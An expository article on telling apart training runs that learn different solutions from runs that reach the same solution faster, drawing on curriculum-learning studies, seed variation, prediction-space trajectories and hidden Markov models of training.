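# How to Tell Whether Two Neural Networks Learned Different Solutions

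## Different solutions, or the same solution sooner

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. The input passes through a series of layers, each of which performs simple arithmetic on the previous layer's output. The arithmetic depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and even a small language model has millions of them. Training sets these weights. Two training runs on the same task often produce networks with the same score, but we can't tell from the score alone whether they do the task in the same way.

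At each step of training, the program runs the network on a batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. The optimizer, the rule for changing the weights, then shifts each weight slightly in a direction that should lower the loss. Engineers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, along the way. The 50 language models in *PolyPythias* (2025), by van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, have between 14 million and 410 million weights. Each was trained for 143,000 steps on batches of 1,024 text sequences, with 154 checkpoints saved.

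Training examples usually arrive in random order, but a curriculum puts them in a planned order, often from easy to hard. In *Curriculum Learning*, Soviany, Ionescu and colleagues (2021) describe its usual parts as a difficulty measure, which ranks the examples, and a scheduler, which sets when harder ones come in. They credit the method with faster convergence (the loss settles after fewer steps) and better accuracy. These are different claims, and conflating them causes a good deal of confusion.

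Training also changes what happens between input and output. Each input produces a pattern of activity in every layer, called its representation in that layer. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) write the representation of a whole set of inputs as a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron (a single unit of the layer). A trained network's "solution" includes both the function it computes and its mechanism, meaning the internal steps from input to output, described at a stated level of detail.

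### Speed effects and mechanism effects

Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, the paper that gave the method its name, proposed that a curriculum can do two things. It can bring training to a minimum faster, and it can bring training to a different, better minimum. (A minimum is a setting of the weights from which every small change would raise the loss.)

Their main experiment used a small network that sorted 32×32 grey images into rectangles, ellipses and triangles. The team trained it first on an easy set of only squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then switched to the full range of shapes, with 20 random seeds for each switching time. Test error was lowest when the easy shapes took up the first half of the allowed 256 passes through the data. Because this curriculum gave the network more distinct examples, the team also trained a control network on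 both sets mixed together from the start. The control did significantly worse. Every run continued until the error on held-out examples stopped falling or the run reached the limit on passes. More training would not help a run that had stopped improving to catch up, so Bengio and colleagues read the result as a sign of different minima. They also report that networks trained with the curriculum had lower test error at the same training error. This is suggestive, but it rests on test error alone, and nobody looked inside the networks.

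Run A omits the curriculum and run B includes it. The curriculum has a pure speed effect if there is an increasing function g such that B at step t behaves like A at step g(t), apart from the variation that changing the random seed would cause. If B trains exactly twice as fast, then g(t) = 2t. But g need not be linear, so B may train quickly at first and slowly later, as long as it passes through A's states in the same order. The curriculum has a mechanism effect if no such g exists, in which case B reaches states that A never passes through.

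"Behaves like" covers every property that anyone measures, and the same g has to work for all of them. If we measure only one property, we can almost always find such a g, because any two smoothly falling loss curves that span the same range line up after a suitable stretch of the time axis. We therefore need at least two properties to test whether the runs differ. Run A also has to be long enough. If B ends at a loss that A never reached only because somebody stopped A early, the missing counterpart isn't evidence that the runs learned different solutions.

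Whether a mechanism effect is possible depends on the shape of the loss over all possible weight settings. If the loss is strictly convex, shaped like a single bowl, every run that converges ends at the same weights, and only the time taken can differ. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe, 2021) solves such a case mathematically. A one-layer network has to separate relevant inputs from irrelevant ones, and easy examples have less noise in the irrelevant inputs. When each example appears only once, training on easy examples first speeds up learning but has minimal effect on final performance. When the network instead trains to convergence on one portion of the data after another, the curriculum has no effect, because the last portion alone determines the end point.

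Multi-layer networks have no such guarantee. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that the choice of optimizer affects only speed in a convex problem, but can also determine which minimum training reaches in a neural network. In one illustration, a small network learned three scrambled versions of a digit-recognition task in turn. From identical starting weights, the Shampoo optimizer produced representations that occupied fewer dimensions than those from two more common optimizers, and the network forgot less of the earlier tasks. Pascanu and colleagues present this as close to a thought experiment, and it compares optimizers rather than data orders, so for data order it shows only that such an effect is possible.

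Large-scale evidence leans towards the view that curricula speed up learning rather than change the solution. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained over 25,000 image classifiers. At the standard length of 35,200 steps, neither easy-first nor hard-first order beat ordinary training. Easy-first order did help at 1,760 or 352 steps, as a speed effect would produce. However, it also helped when some of the training labels were wrong, which speed alone doesn't obviously explain. Equal final accuracy is also only weak evidence that networks learned the same solution.

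### A worked example

Suppose run A's loss at step t is 2 × 2^(−t/1000), so it starts at 2 and halves every 1,000 steps. Run B's loss also starts at 2 but halves every 500 steps. We also test both runs out of distribution (OOD), on inputs that differ systematically from the training data. In both runs, OOD accuracy in percent is 90 minus 40 times the loss.

| Step | Loss of A | OOD accuracy of A | Loss of B | OOD accuracy of B |
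|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 10% | 2.0 | 10% |
| 500 | 1.414 | 33% | 1.0 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 50% | 0.5 | 70% |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 70% | 0.125 | 85% |

A matched-step comparison evaluates both runs after the same number of updates. At step 1,000, OOD accuracy is 50% for A and 70% for B. A matched-loss comparison uses checkpoints with the same loss on the same evaluation data. A reaches loss 1.0 at step 1,000 and B reaches it at step 500, and both have 50% OOD accuracy at that point. The function g(t) = 2t maps every step of B to the step at which A has the same loss and OOD accuracy. The curriculum therefore made B learn twice as fast without improving its OOD accuracy at a given loss.

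Now suppose the loss curves are the same, but B scores 70% at loss 1.0. Matching B's loss at step 500 requires g(500) to be 1,000, the only step at which A has loss 1.0. Matching its OOD accuracy requires g(500) to be 2,000, the only step at which A scores 70%. A function can't take both values at step 500, so no stretching of the time axis turns A into B. If 20 points is more than a change of seed would produce, the curriculum had a mechanism effect. B may well be faster too, since a curriculum can have both effects. We still don't know what B computes differently.

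This calculation closely resembles the one for effective robustness, which *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) defines as acc_out − β(acc_in). Here acc_out is a model's OOD accuracy, acc_in is its accuracy on familiar data, and β(acc_in) is the OOD accuracy that a fit to many baseline models predicts from acc_in. If we replace familiar accuracy with loss, B in the changed example has an effective robustness of 70 − 50 = 20 points. The example uses a straight line for convenience, but *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) points out that some shifts between familiar and unfamiliar data follow no linear trend, so comparing real checkpoints at equal loss is safer than extrapolating along a line.

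Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, applied the same logic to over 6,000 checkpoints of language models. They plotted each checkpoint's loss on one dataset against its loss on another. If a change to the recipe alters the relation between the two losses, the new checkpoints form a new curve, which is evidence that the models differ. Otherwise, they stay on the old curve. Changing the pretraining text moved the curve substantially, while changing model size or optimizer settings hardly moved it. This result doesn't show whether the order of the text matters. Llama and Mamba models, whose designs are quite different, also fell on nearly the same curve, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues ask whether the designs converge to similar solutions. The shared curve can't settle this, because the models could still differ in ways that these two losses don't reveal.

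### Levels at which two networks can differ

Two networks can differ in their weights, their representations, their outputs on familiar inputs, their outputs on unfamiliar inputs, or their algorithm (the procedure they carry out, described in steps a person could follow). A match or mismatch at one level often doesn't hold at another.

Two pupils can use different algorithms for multiplication and still agree on familiar problems. Suppose one has memorized the times table up to 12 and the other adds repeatedly. Both answer 42 for 6 × 7, but only the pupil who adds has a method for 13 × 14. A third pupil who adds repeatedly in Roman numerals uses the same algorithm as the second but writes down different symbols, which is a difference in representation.

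Weights are the least informative level of comparison, because two training runs can end very far apart in weight space and still compute exactly the same function. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) shows this by reordering neurons. Take a hidden layer (one between input and output) with incoming weights W₁, offsets b₁ and outgoing weights W₂, and let P be a matrix that reorders its neurons. Replace W₁ by PW₁, b₁ by Pb₁ and W₂ by W₂Pᵀ. The second reordering cancels the first, so the output is the same for every input. A layer of d neurons allows d! such orders, and the counts for separate layers multiply, as *Model Merging* (2026) notes. For ResNet50, a common image classifier, *Git Re-Basin* puts the total at 10^55109.

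Reordering the neurons also reorders the columns of the representation matrix, so anyone comparing representations must first decide which changes to ignore. Most measures ignore the order of neurons, and many also ignore rotations. Klabunde and colleagues describe a dispute over whether to ignore all invertible linear transformations. A following layer could undo any of them, which is a reason to ignore them, but some measures would then treat very different representations as equivalent.

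Networks can have different internal representations even when their outputs agree on every input we can check. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studied tiny networks that take a pixel's position and return its color, so one picture shows a network's output for every pixel position. One network, produced by an open-ended evolutionary search, draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained another by ordinary gradient descent to draw the same skull. Each neuron's activity can also be viewed as a picture, and these pictures differed radically between the two networks. The evolved network built the skull from fairly clean, reusable parts, while in the trained network those parts were scattered and tangled. This is a clear case of one function with two mechanisms, although the domain is a toy one and the two search processes differ far more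 than two data orders do.

Klabunde and colleagues explain that if two networks give different outputs for the same input, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. But networks with different representations can still give the same outputs. Agreement on one set of inputs also doesn't guarantee agreement on others, because the test inputs may be easy, and unfamiliar inputs tend to magnify differences.

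In a recent curriculum experiment, the answer depended on the level of comparison. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained language models on the same text samples in random order and in orders based on word frequency, the age at which people learn words, or the variety of verbs. They summarized the weights of the smallest models with 14 statistics and fitted a statistical model that divides training into five phases. All the orderings shared the same phases and differed mainly in how long they stayed in each, which looks like a speed effect with a nonlinear g. But the final models differed on particular points of grammar. Averaged over model sizes, the verb ordering gained about 9 percentage points on one kind of question, and the frequency ordering lost about 14 on phrases such as "at most".

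The two findings are compatible. The five phases are a coarse description, so models can still differ a lot within each one. The grammar scores compare models after equal amounts of text, so some of the gap could still come from differences in learning speed. Sorting the text also changed the mix of sources over time (the frequency ordering put more computer code early), so the experiment can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of subject matter.

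### Seed variation as the noise floor

A run's random seed determines its starting weights and, usually, the order of its examples. Two runs of the same recipe with different seeds produce different networks. The size of that difference is called the seed variation, and any claimed effect of a curriculum has to be larger than it.

Even without a curriculum, networks with the same accuracy but different seeds can disagree on a surprising number of questions. Van der Wal and colleagues trained ten seeds at each of five model sizes and found that accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, apart from two runs whose loss had spiked. But on individual answers, agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000 and then settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement.

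The floor also changes during training. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much next-word predictions differ between seeds. After an initial uniform phase, the predictions converge sharply, diverge sharply, then slowly converge again, though this last convergence never really happens in small models. The difference between seeds at the end of training is therefore a poor estimate of the floor at a checkpoint halfway through.

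Whether an effect is consistent across seeds also depends on the measurement. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests a schedule that trains on synthetic data before ordinary text. Across three seeds, the schedule changed scores on a grammar benchmark by −0.3 to +0.9 points, while the baseline runs alone differed by up to 1.6 points. A researcher who ran only one seed could have concluded that the schedule helped or that it hurt. But the effect on each category of downstream task had the same direction in all three seeds.

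In the changed worked example, the next step is to train A several more times and test each run at loss 1.0. If the scores range from 47% to 53%, B's 70% stands out. If they range from 45% to 72%, it doesn't, and the more interesting finding is that recipe A alone leads to several solutions. A curriculum might then change how often each solution appears, and detecting that requires training both recipes with many seeds.

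More seeds don't protect against a badly chosen baseline. *Curriculum Learning with Adam* (2023) reexamined a method that gives each example a changing weight during training. It replicated the original speed gain, but the gain persisted when the weights no longer depended on the examples. With the Adam optimizer properly tuned, training without a curriculum did equally well or better. The apparent effect of data order came from the way the overall size of the example weights rose during training.

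### Kinds of fingerprint

Nobody can compare two networks in every respect, so researchers choose a fingerprint, a measurable property that they use to decide whether two networks share a mechanism. The main kinds are these:

- Comparison at equal loss, or at equal progress by some other measure, checks whether two runs still differ once neither has a head start.
- OOD and shortcut tests use unfamiliar inputs to find out which features a network relies on, including shortcuts, features that predict the answer in the training data but are not what the task is about.
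- Analysis of internal dynamics follows how a network's activity changes from moment to moment as it works through an input, for example while it holds something in memory.
- Similarity scores such as CKA (centered kernel alignment) express as a number, from 0 to 1 in the case of CKA, how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs in their representations.
- Stitching feeds the early layers of one network into the late layers of another through a small trained connecting layer, and checks whether the combination still does the task.
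- Reverse engineering tries to recover the algorithm itself from the weights and activity, so that a researcher can compare two procedures step by step.

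## Training runs that follow the same path at different speeds

When a curriculum changes only the speed of training, some function g matches each step of one run to a step of the other. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) avoided searching for g by calculating how far each saved network had progressed towards the right answers. They lined the runs up by that number instead of by step count, then measured how far apart the runs still were.

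### Networks as lists of probabilities

Mao and colleagues ignore the weights and the hidden layers. They run a network on a fixed set of N images and record the probability that it assigns to each of C classes for each image. The whole list is one point in what they call the prediction space. Two networks of completely different design have points in the same space, provided that both classify the same images. For CIFAR-10, a collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, the space has 450,000 dimensions. (That is nine free numbers per image, since the ten probabilities must add up to 1.)

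Two useful landmarks are "ignorance", which assigns each of the C classes probability 1/C on every image, and "truth", which assigns probability 1 to the correct class. A network usually starts training near ignorance and ends near truth if it fits its training data.

For the distance between two networks u and v, the team uses the Bhattacharyya distance, averaged over images:

d_B(u, v) = −(1/N) Σₙ log Σ_c √(pᵤⁿ(c) · pᵥⁿ(c))

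Here pᵤⁿ(c) is the probability that network u gives to class c for image n. If both networks give identical probabilities for an image, the inner sum is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the image adds nothing to the distance. The less the two sets of probabilities overlap, the smaller the sum and the larger the distance. The logarithm keeps the distance from saturating when there are thousands of images. Many other distances do saturate, so nearly all pairs of networks look equally far apart.

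If v is the truth, only the correct class contributes to the inner sum, and the formula reduces to half the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers. So the loss measures a network's distance from the truth. Two networks can have the same loss and still disagree, just as two towns can both be 50 km from Paris and 100 km from each other.

### Progress, and distance at equal progress

To measure every network's progress on a common scale, Mao and colleagues take the square roots of a network's probabilities for each image. The squares of these roots add up to 1, so the roots are the coordinates of a point on a sphere, where the shortest path between two points is an arc of a great circle. Moving every image's point along its arc from ignorance to truth, all at the same fractional rate, traces the geodesic, the shortest path between the two landmarks. A network's progress is the position,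 from 0 to 1, of the nearest point on the geodesic, which is the one with the smallest arc length to the network, averaged over the images.

The study uses the geodesic only for measurement. No training run follows it, perhaps because real networks learn easy images early and confusing ones late, while along the geodesic the predictions for all images improve together.

The team then interpolates between checkpoints, so that each run has a network at every value of progress s, and defines the distance between two runs as

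d_traj(A, B) = ∫₀¹ d_B(A(s), B(s)) ds

This is the average distance between the runs at equal progress. Their argument for it starts with a run whose states are u(0), u(1), u(2) and so on. Keeping only u(0), u(2), u(4) and so on gives a second run that follows the same path at twice the speed. But if we add up the distances between the two runs at each step, the total is positive, so the runs look different.

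In a made-up case with one image and two classes, run A's probability for the correct class goes through 0.500, 0.691, 0.854, 0.962 and 1, which are equal steps of progress. Run B skips every second value, so it follows the same path in half as many steps.

| Step | Probability in A | Probability in B | Distance at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.691 | 0.854 | 0.019 |
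| 2 | 0.854 | 1.000 | 0.079 |

At progress 0.5, A is at step 2 and B is at step 1. Both have probability 0.854, so the distance is zero, as it should be.

Now suppose run A learns three images together, so at progress 0.5 it gives the correct label for each a probability of 0.854. Run C learns them one after another, and at some point its probabilities are 1, 0.854 and 0.5. Its progress is then also 0.5, but its distance from A is 0.053. Changing the speed of either run can't remove this distance, because A never has a probability of 1 on one image while still at 0.5 on another. Their losses also differ (0.158 for A and 0.284 for C), so comparing runs at equal progress isn't quite the same as comparing them at equal loss.

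Comparing networks at equal progress can be very different from comparing them at equal accuracy. Mao and colleagues prove that a ten-class network that is certain of every answer, but wrong on two thirds of them, still has a progress of 1. The networks they trained rarely behaved like that on the training images. Progress tracked training error closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and test error fairly closely (R² = 0.88), and the team thinks that aligning the runs by training error would have led to similar conclusions. At low error, however, one convolutional design had markedly less progress than the others, and the largest network had markedly more.

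### What 2,296 runs had in common

In the main experiment, Mao and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 in 3,120 configurations and kept 2,296 after dropping the runs that broke down numerically. They used six network designs: a fully connected network, two convolutional ones (which slide small filters across the image), a small and a large residual network (convolutional, with connections that skip layers), and a vision transformer (which relates patches of the image to one another). They combined these with three optimizers, three batch sizes and ten random seeds, and trained with and without weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) and with and without randomly cropped and flipped images. Saving each run at about 70 moments gave 151,407 checkpoints. A smaller experiment on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, gave another 792 checkpoints.

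They then looked for a low-dimensional map of all these points, using a method related to principal component analysis. The method chooses coordinates that preserve the distances between pairs of networks as well as possible, and "explained stress" measures how much of that structure a given number of coordinates preserves. Three coordinates explain 76% for CIFAR-10, and 50 explain 98%. For ImageNet, three explain 84%. For predictions on the held-out CIFAR-10 test images, three explain 63%.

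That is very few dimensions out of 450,000. But the 76% is limited evidence that the runs follow the same path. The first coordinate mostly separates networks by their distance from truth, meaning how well trained they are, and every run has to get from ignorance to truth whatever path it takes. A low-dimensional space can also contain many different paths. The trajectory distance is better evidence because it removes differences in progress before comparing the runs.

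For that comparison, the team kept the runs that reached zero training error and grouped them by trajectory distance. The runs fell into two groups by network design, with fully connected networks and vision transformers in one and convolutional networks in the other. Each group was about 0.1 wide. The optimizer and batch size mattered much less. Among convolutional networks, runs with the Adam optimizer resembled one another more than they resembled runs with plain gradient descent. Weight decay and image cropping hardly mattered.

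Changing the optimizer does move the path, but by an amount that would be hard to see with one run per optimizer. At equal progress, a typical network lay about 0.05 from the average of the networks that differed from it only in their starting weights. Grouping the seed-averaged runs with a cutoff of 0.05 still separates nearly all the settings from each other. So within a family of designs, most settings lie roughly 0.05 to 0.1 apart, or one to two times the typical variation between seeds.

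Network size came closest to changing only the speed of training. The large residual network has 43.9 million weights and the small one 0.3 million, yet they followed very similar paths, and the large one had made more progress after the same number of updates. The larger ResNet-50 and smaller ResNet-18, also residual networks, showed the same pattern on ImageNet. Mao and colleagues conclude that the two sizes make the same kind of predictions and that larger networks "simply learn faster". The 43.9-million-weight network also got further, with a median test error of 9.6% against 17.6% for the small one. The researchers suggest that better training methods could take small networks equally far, but they didn't test this.

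### What a shared path leaves open

None of the 2,296 configurations used a curriculum; every run drew its examples in random order from the same images. But Mao and colleagues came fairly close to varying the schedule in a side experiment. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then switched to the true labels, using three sets of random labels and ten starting points. After the switch, the networks moved back towards the ordinary path, joined it at various places, and followed it to the truth. Most were within 0.15 of normally trained networks by a progress of about 0.27, which typically took fewer than three passes through the data. This suggests that early training doesn't permanently affect predictions, even under a harsh test. However, the experiment covered only one network design and one optimizer, and random labels contain nothing to learn. An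 easy-to-hard order teaches the network real features early on, and those might persist through later training.

A later paper makes the shared path look less informative about mechanisms. In *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) trained linear models on CIFAR-10, some directly on the pixels and some after a fixed preprocessing step. A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results, so it has no hidden layers in which to learn features. The linear models didn't fit the data perfectly, but they swept out a region of prediction space quite similar to that of the deep networks, with some visible differences. A map built from the linear models alone also represented the deep networks faithfully.

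The mathematics of the linear case explains why. Let r_t be the list of errors on all the training inputs at step t. With learning rate α, gradient descent gives

r_{t+1} = (I − αK) r_t

where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and K records how strongly the inputs correlate with one another. Along each independent direction of K, with strength λ, the error shrinks by the factor 1 − αλ at every step. Take α = 0.5. After ten steps, a direction with λ = 1 has 0.1% of its error left, while a direction with λ = 0.01 has 95% left. In natural images, text and sound, these strengths fall off steeply, so any model trained this way learns a few strong directions quickly and the others slowly. The data set the order of learning, and the model has little say in it.

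If a linear classifier and a deep network can share most of a path, two deep networks that share a path may also work differently inside, so a match is weak evidence of a common mechanism. A mismatch larger than seed variation is much better evidence of a difference, because the predictions themselves diverge and training speed alone can't explain that. If the training data determines the path, then Mao and colleagues held constant the factor that a curriculum changes.

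There is also evidence that the choice of optimizer affects a network's internal representations more than its predictions suggest. *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* (2026) compares the routes that representations take under four optimizers, over 30 paired seeds, with test accuracy matched at about 71%. It divides the length of each route by the straight-line distance between its ends, so a perfectly direct route would score 1. Adam scored 2.66, plain gradient descent 2.08, and a method designed to take direct steps in representation space 1.90. Adam also took a longer route than plain gradient descent, despite needing fewer steps (47 against 62). Route length doesn't depend on speed, so the optimizers differ in more than speed. But Adam may only wobble more along the same general route, and the ratio can't distinguish that from following a different one. The experiments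 also restricted training to small random subspaces of the networks' weights, with 36 or 48 dimensions in the repeat experiments, so the result may not apply to ordinary training.

The choice of inputs also limits the method. The predictions in the main study came from ordinary photographs, and a map built from only 50 training images reproduced the distances among all the networks quite well. A map that changes so little when most of the images are removed is unlikely to reflect a feature that matters for one image in a thousand, or one that matters only on the unfamiliar inputs used in OOD tests.

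### The order in which language models learn

Two newer studies, of language models rather than image classifiers, also find that different models learn in a similar order. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared the probabilities that over 1,400 checkpoints assigned to words in natural sentences. They also computed n-gram probabilities, which come from counting how often a word follows the previous n − 1 words in the training text. With n = 1, this is the word's frequency.

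All the models went through the same stages. Their predictions first resembled word frequencies, then two-word statistics, then three-word statistics, and so on up to five, moving away from each simpler pattern as they approached the next. In the cleanest comparison, the team trained a transformer (the standard design), a Mamba model and an RWKV model, which process text in quite different ways, on the same sequences at the same steps. From step 80 on, the word probabilities of any two of these models had a correlation of at least 0.93 at the same step, with no adjustment for speed, where 1 is a perfect match.

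High agreement is easier to reach on this measure than on the one Mao and colleagues used to compare designs, so the result isn't clear evidence of stronger agreement than they found. Nearly any model gives "the" a higher probability than "ladybird", and this alone raises the correlation. Michaelov and colleagues found that word frequency, n-gram probability and similarity of meaning to the context together account for up to 98% of the variation in the models' word probabilities. The differences between how a transformer and a Mamba model work may show up in the remaining variation. The specially trained runs also lasted only 4,000 steps.

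Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tracked skills rather than word probabilities. They wrote 91 small tasks, such as copying a word, turning "run" into "running", or naming a country's capital. Of these, 38 were chains of simpler tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They recorded when each of several public models, with 410 million to 13 billion weights, first passed a fixed accuracy on each task. The models learned the tasks at different times but in a similar order. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the orders (1 for identical, 0 for unrelated) averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came first, and multistep arithmetic was among the last. One model was trained mainly on code and another mainly on ordinary prose, so the order stayed similar despite some variation in the training data.

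The consistency disappeared when Liu and colleagues tried a relative threshold, under which a model has learned a task once it reaches a set fraction of its own best score. One plausible reason is that a fixed threshold mixes timing with difficulty. Tasks that a model never masters all go into a single bin at the end, so two models match on these tasks simply because the tasks are hard for both. The relative threshold measures only when each model does most of its improving. Whether runs trained on two curricula follow the same path can therefore depend on how the researcher defines a milestone.

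### Hidden Markov models of training

Researchers can choose milestones by hand or use a statistical model to divide the run into phases. One such model, the hidden Markov model, assumes that the run is in one of a few hidden states at each checkpoint. Each state has its own typical measurements, and the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current one. The states are inferred from the measurements alone.

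In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced this method for training runs. A network has too many weights to use directly, so they reduced each checkpoint to 14 statistics, such as the average size of the weights and the spread of their singular values (how strongly a weight matrix stretches its input in each direction). The result is a "training map", a diagram of the states and the moves between them that occur in at least one run.

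Such a map can detect runs that take different paths, at least in some settings. With 40 seeds of a standard image classifier, the map was a straight line, and all the runs visited the same states in the same order. When Hu and colleagues removed two components that keep the training of such networks stable, the map forked. Runs on the fast branch reached the target accuracy after 3,530 steps on average, while runs that went through a different state needed 7,260. They call this kind of state a detour because some runs skip it and the runs that linger in it converge later. A detour is more than a difference in speed, since the slow runs visit a state that the fast ones never enter, but both groups can still reach the same solution.

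Van der Wal and colleagues applied the method, with five states, to the 50 language models of *PolyPythias*. The maps were straight lines for all but the two 410-million-weight runs whose loss had spiked. These two runs entered one state too early, never made the normal move to the next, and left the usual path long before their scores fell. So the method can identify a run in trouble, but it is less clear what it shows about mechanisms. Van der Wal and colleagues suggested that future work look for links between the states and the formation of circuits, small groups of components that carry out a recognizable operation.

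### Four orderings of the same text

Elgaar and Amiri used this tool in their curriculum experiment, where they found the same five phases with samples in random order and under all three curricula. The training text came from The Pile, a large collection of web pages, code, scientific papers and other text, and was split into samples of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). Two curricula ordered samples by word frequency and by the age at which people learn words, with each sample's score averaged over its words. The third scored each sample by dividing its number of different verbs by the square root of its total number of verbs, so a sample with 100 verbs, 40 of them different, scores 40 ÷ 10 = 4. Each curriculum went from low scores to high, and each run saw every sample once, for a total of 300 billion tokens.

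Elgaar and Amiri compared all three scores with the loss that trained models had on each sample. Higher scores went with higher loss, with average correlations of 0.62 for age, 0.73 for frequency and 0.76 for verbs. Low-to-high frequency therefore runs roughly from easy to hard, even though it puts rare words first. Computer code, for example, has few ordinary words and few verbs, and is easy for language models to predict.

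Elgaar and Amiri trained Pythia models at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights under all four orderings, and a model with 1 billion weights under only the random and verb orderings. They fit one hidden Markov model, using the 14 statistics of Hu and colleagues, jointly to the 14-million-weight runs from all four orderings, so that a label such as P2 means the same phase in each. The frequency ordering stayed longer in P2, and the other two curricula stayed longer in P3 before they reached the last phase. Elgaar and Amiri reason that a curriculum that produced a qualitatively different trajectory would need its own states or its own transitions between them, and they found neither.

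To test whether any sorted order would work equally well, they also trained a 31-million-weight model on the verb ordering in reverse. The direction mattered. Through most of training, the reversed run had lower average accuracy over eight benchmarks than the low-to-high run, and the curriculum's late advantage disappeared.

### Could five phases hide a new mechanism?

The shared phases are weaker evidence for a speed effect than they look. If two runs both go through P1 to P5 in order, their phase labels can always be lined up by stretching the time axis, as with a single loss curve. Elgaar and Amiri also report a measurement that might not line up under the same stretching.

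That measurement is singular entropy, which describes the output head, the last weight matrix, which turns the network's internal activity into a score for every token. It is 0 if all the singular values of the matrix are equal, and it rises as a few of them come to dominate. In models with up to 160 million weights, random order led to a sharp rise late in training, and in the smaller models the loss got worse at the same time. None of the three low-to-high curricula showed that late spike. So by step 143,000, a small model trained on shuffled text had entered a state that its sorted counterparts had not. The sorted models might have reached it with more text, which would make this a difference in speed, or they might never have reached it. Training ended at 300 billion tokens, too early to tell. The 14-million-weight models are among those with the spike, but the five-phase map of these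 same models doesn't give it a state of its own.

The map could miss such a thing because the 14 statistics average over the whole network, which dilutes a change confined to the output head. Elgaar and Amiri also rescale each statistic's trajectory before fitting, so that large quantities don't dominate. The method of Hu and colleagues does this separately for each run, giving every statistic a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Suppose the average weight size grows from 10 to 20 in one run and from 10 to 40 in another, with the same shape of curve. After this rescaling, the two curves are identical, even though the weights grew three times as much in the second run.

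The number of states is no safeguard either. Elgaar and Amiri tried 1 to 20 states, and five scored best on two standard criteria. Such criteria reward a good fit and penalize every extra parameter. In the version that Hu and colleagues describe, each state has 14 means and a 14-by-14 covariance matrix, which makes 119 parameters. If only one of the four orderings used a sixth state, that state would have to improve the fit to a quarter of the runs enough to outweigh the penalty for all 119. The result shows that five states summarize the runs compactly, but it is only weak evidence about whether a rarer state exists.

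The shared phases could also come from the learning rate, which rose and then fell on the same schedule in all the orderings. Van der Wal and colleagues noticed that how fast the representations changed in their Pythia runs roughly followed this schedule. If the weight statistics also follow it, some of the phase boundaries may reflect the learning rate more than anything the model has learned.

The map can detect divergences like the one Hu and colleagues produced by destabilizing a network, or those that spoiled two of the *PolyPythias* runs, and no curriculum caused one. But neither study checked whether runs on different branches ended up with different mechanisms, so nobody has shown that the method can distinguish two healthy networks that compute the same thing in different ways.

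### Seeds and subject matter

The finding about time spent in each phase is better supported, because there is a baseline for it. Van der Wal and colleagues found that across ten seeds of the 14-million-weight model, the timing of transitions had a standard deviation of 700 to 3,500 steps, out of 143,000. Their phases come from a separate fit and may not match those of Elgaar and Amiri. As a rough guide, though, a curriculum that moves a boundary by 20,000 steps has changed the timing, while a shift of 2,000 steps could be ordinary variation between seeds.

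The grammar scores are much less protected against chance, because Elgaar and Amiri trained three seeds per ordering at the two smallest sizes but only one at larger sizes. On questions about phrases such as "at most", the random-order model scored 95.3% with 160 million weights and 85.6% with 410 million. The age ordering fell from 75.1% to 65.6% between 31 and 70 million. Larger models shouldn't do worse, so these drops suggest that single runs vary by about ten points on this test, which makes the frequency ordering's average deficit of 14 points hard to interpret. The verb ordering's gain on its best kind of question looks more reliable. It was 12, 19 and 14 points at the three smallest sizes, then 1 point, then slightly negative. This fading gain could mean that the ordering speeds up learning in small models, which learn more slowly, or that it leads to a different solution that helps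 only small models. Comparing the models at equal loss would help to separate these explanations.

Sorting also changed when the model saw different subject matter, which complicates the reverse-order control. Code is concentrated at the low end of all three scores, while general web text has high frequency and verb scores. Besides going from hard to easy, the reversed run therefore saw much of its ordinary prose early and much of its code and markup late, just before it was tested on benchmarks written mostly in ordinary prose. That could explain its lower accuracy even if difficulty played no part. The reversed run's singular entropy rose earlier and higher than the low-to-high run's, but ended well below the random run's. If sorting in either direction protects the output head, easy-to-hard order can't be the whole cause, and the grouping of similar texts becomes a serious candidate.

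A model partway through a sorted run has seen only the easier part of the data, so its lead over a random-order model might come from the choice of text rather than the order. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) tested this on three curricula whose scores peaked before the end of training, by shuffling the data used up to the best checkpoint and training again. The shuffled subset beat the ordinary random baseline, and the same subset in sorted order did better still, so both the selection and the order helped. But this compares scores after equal amounts of data, and a model that merely learned faster would also score higher.

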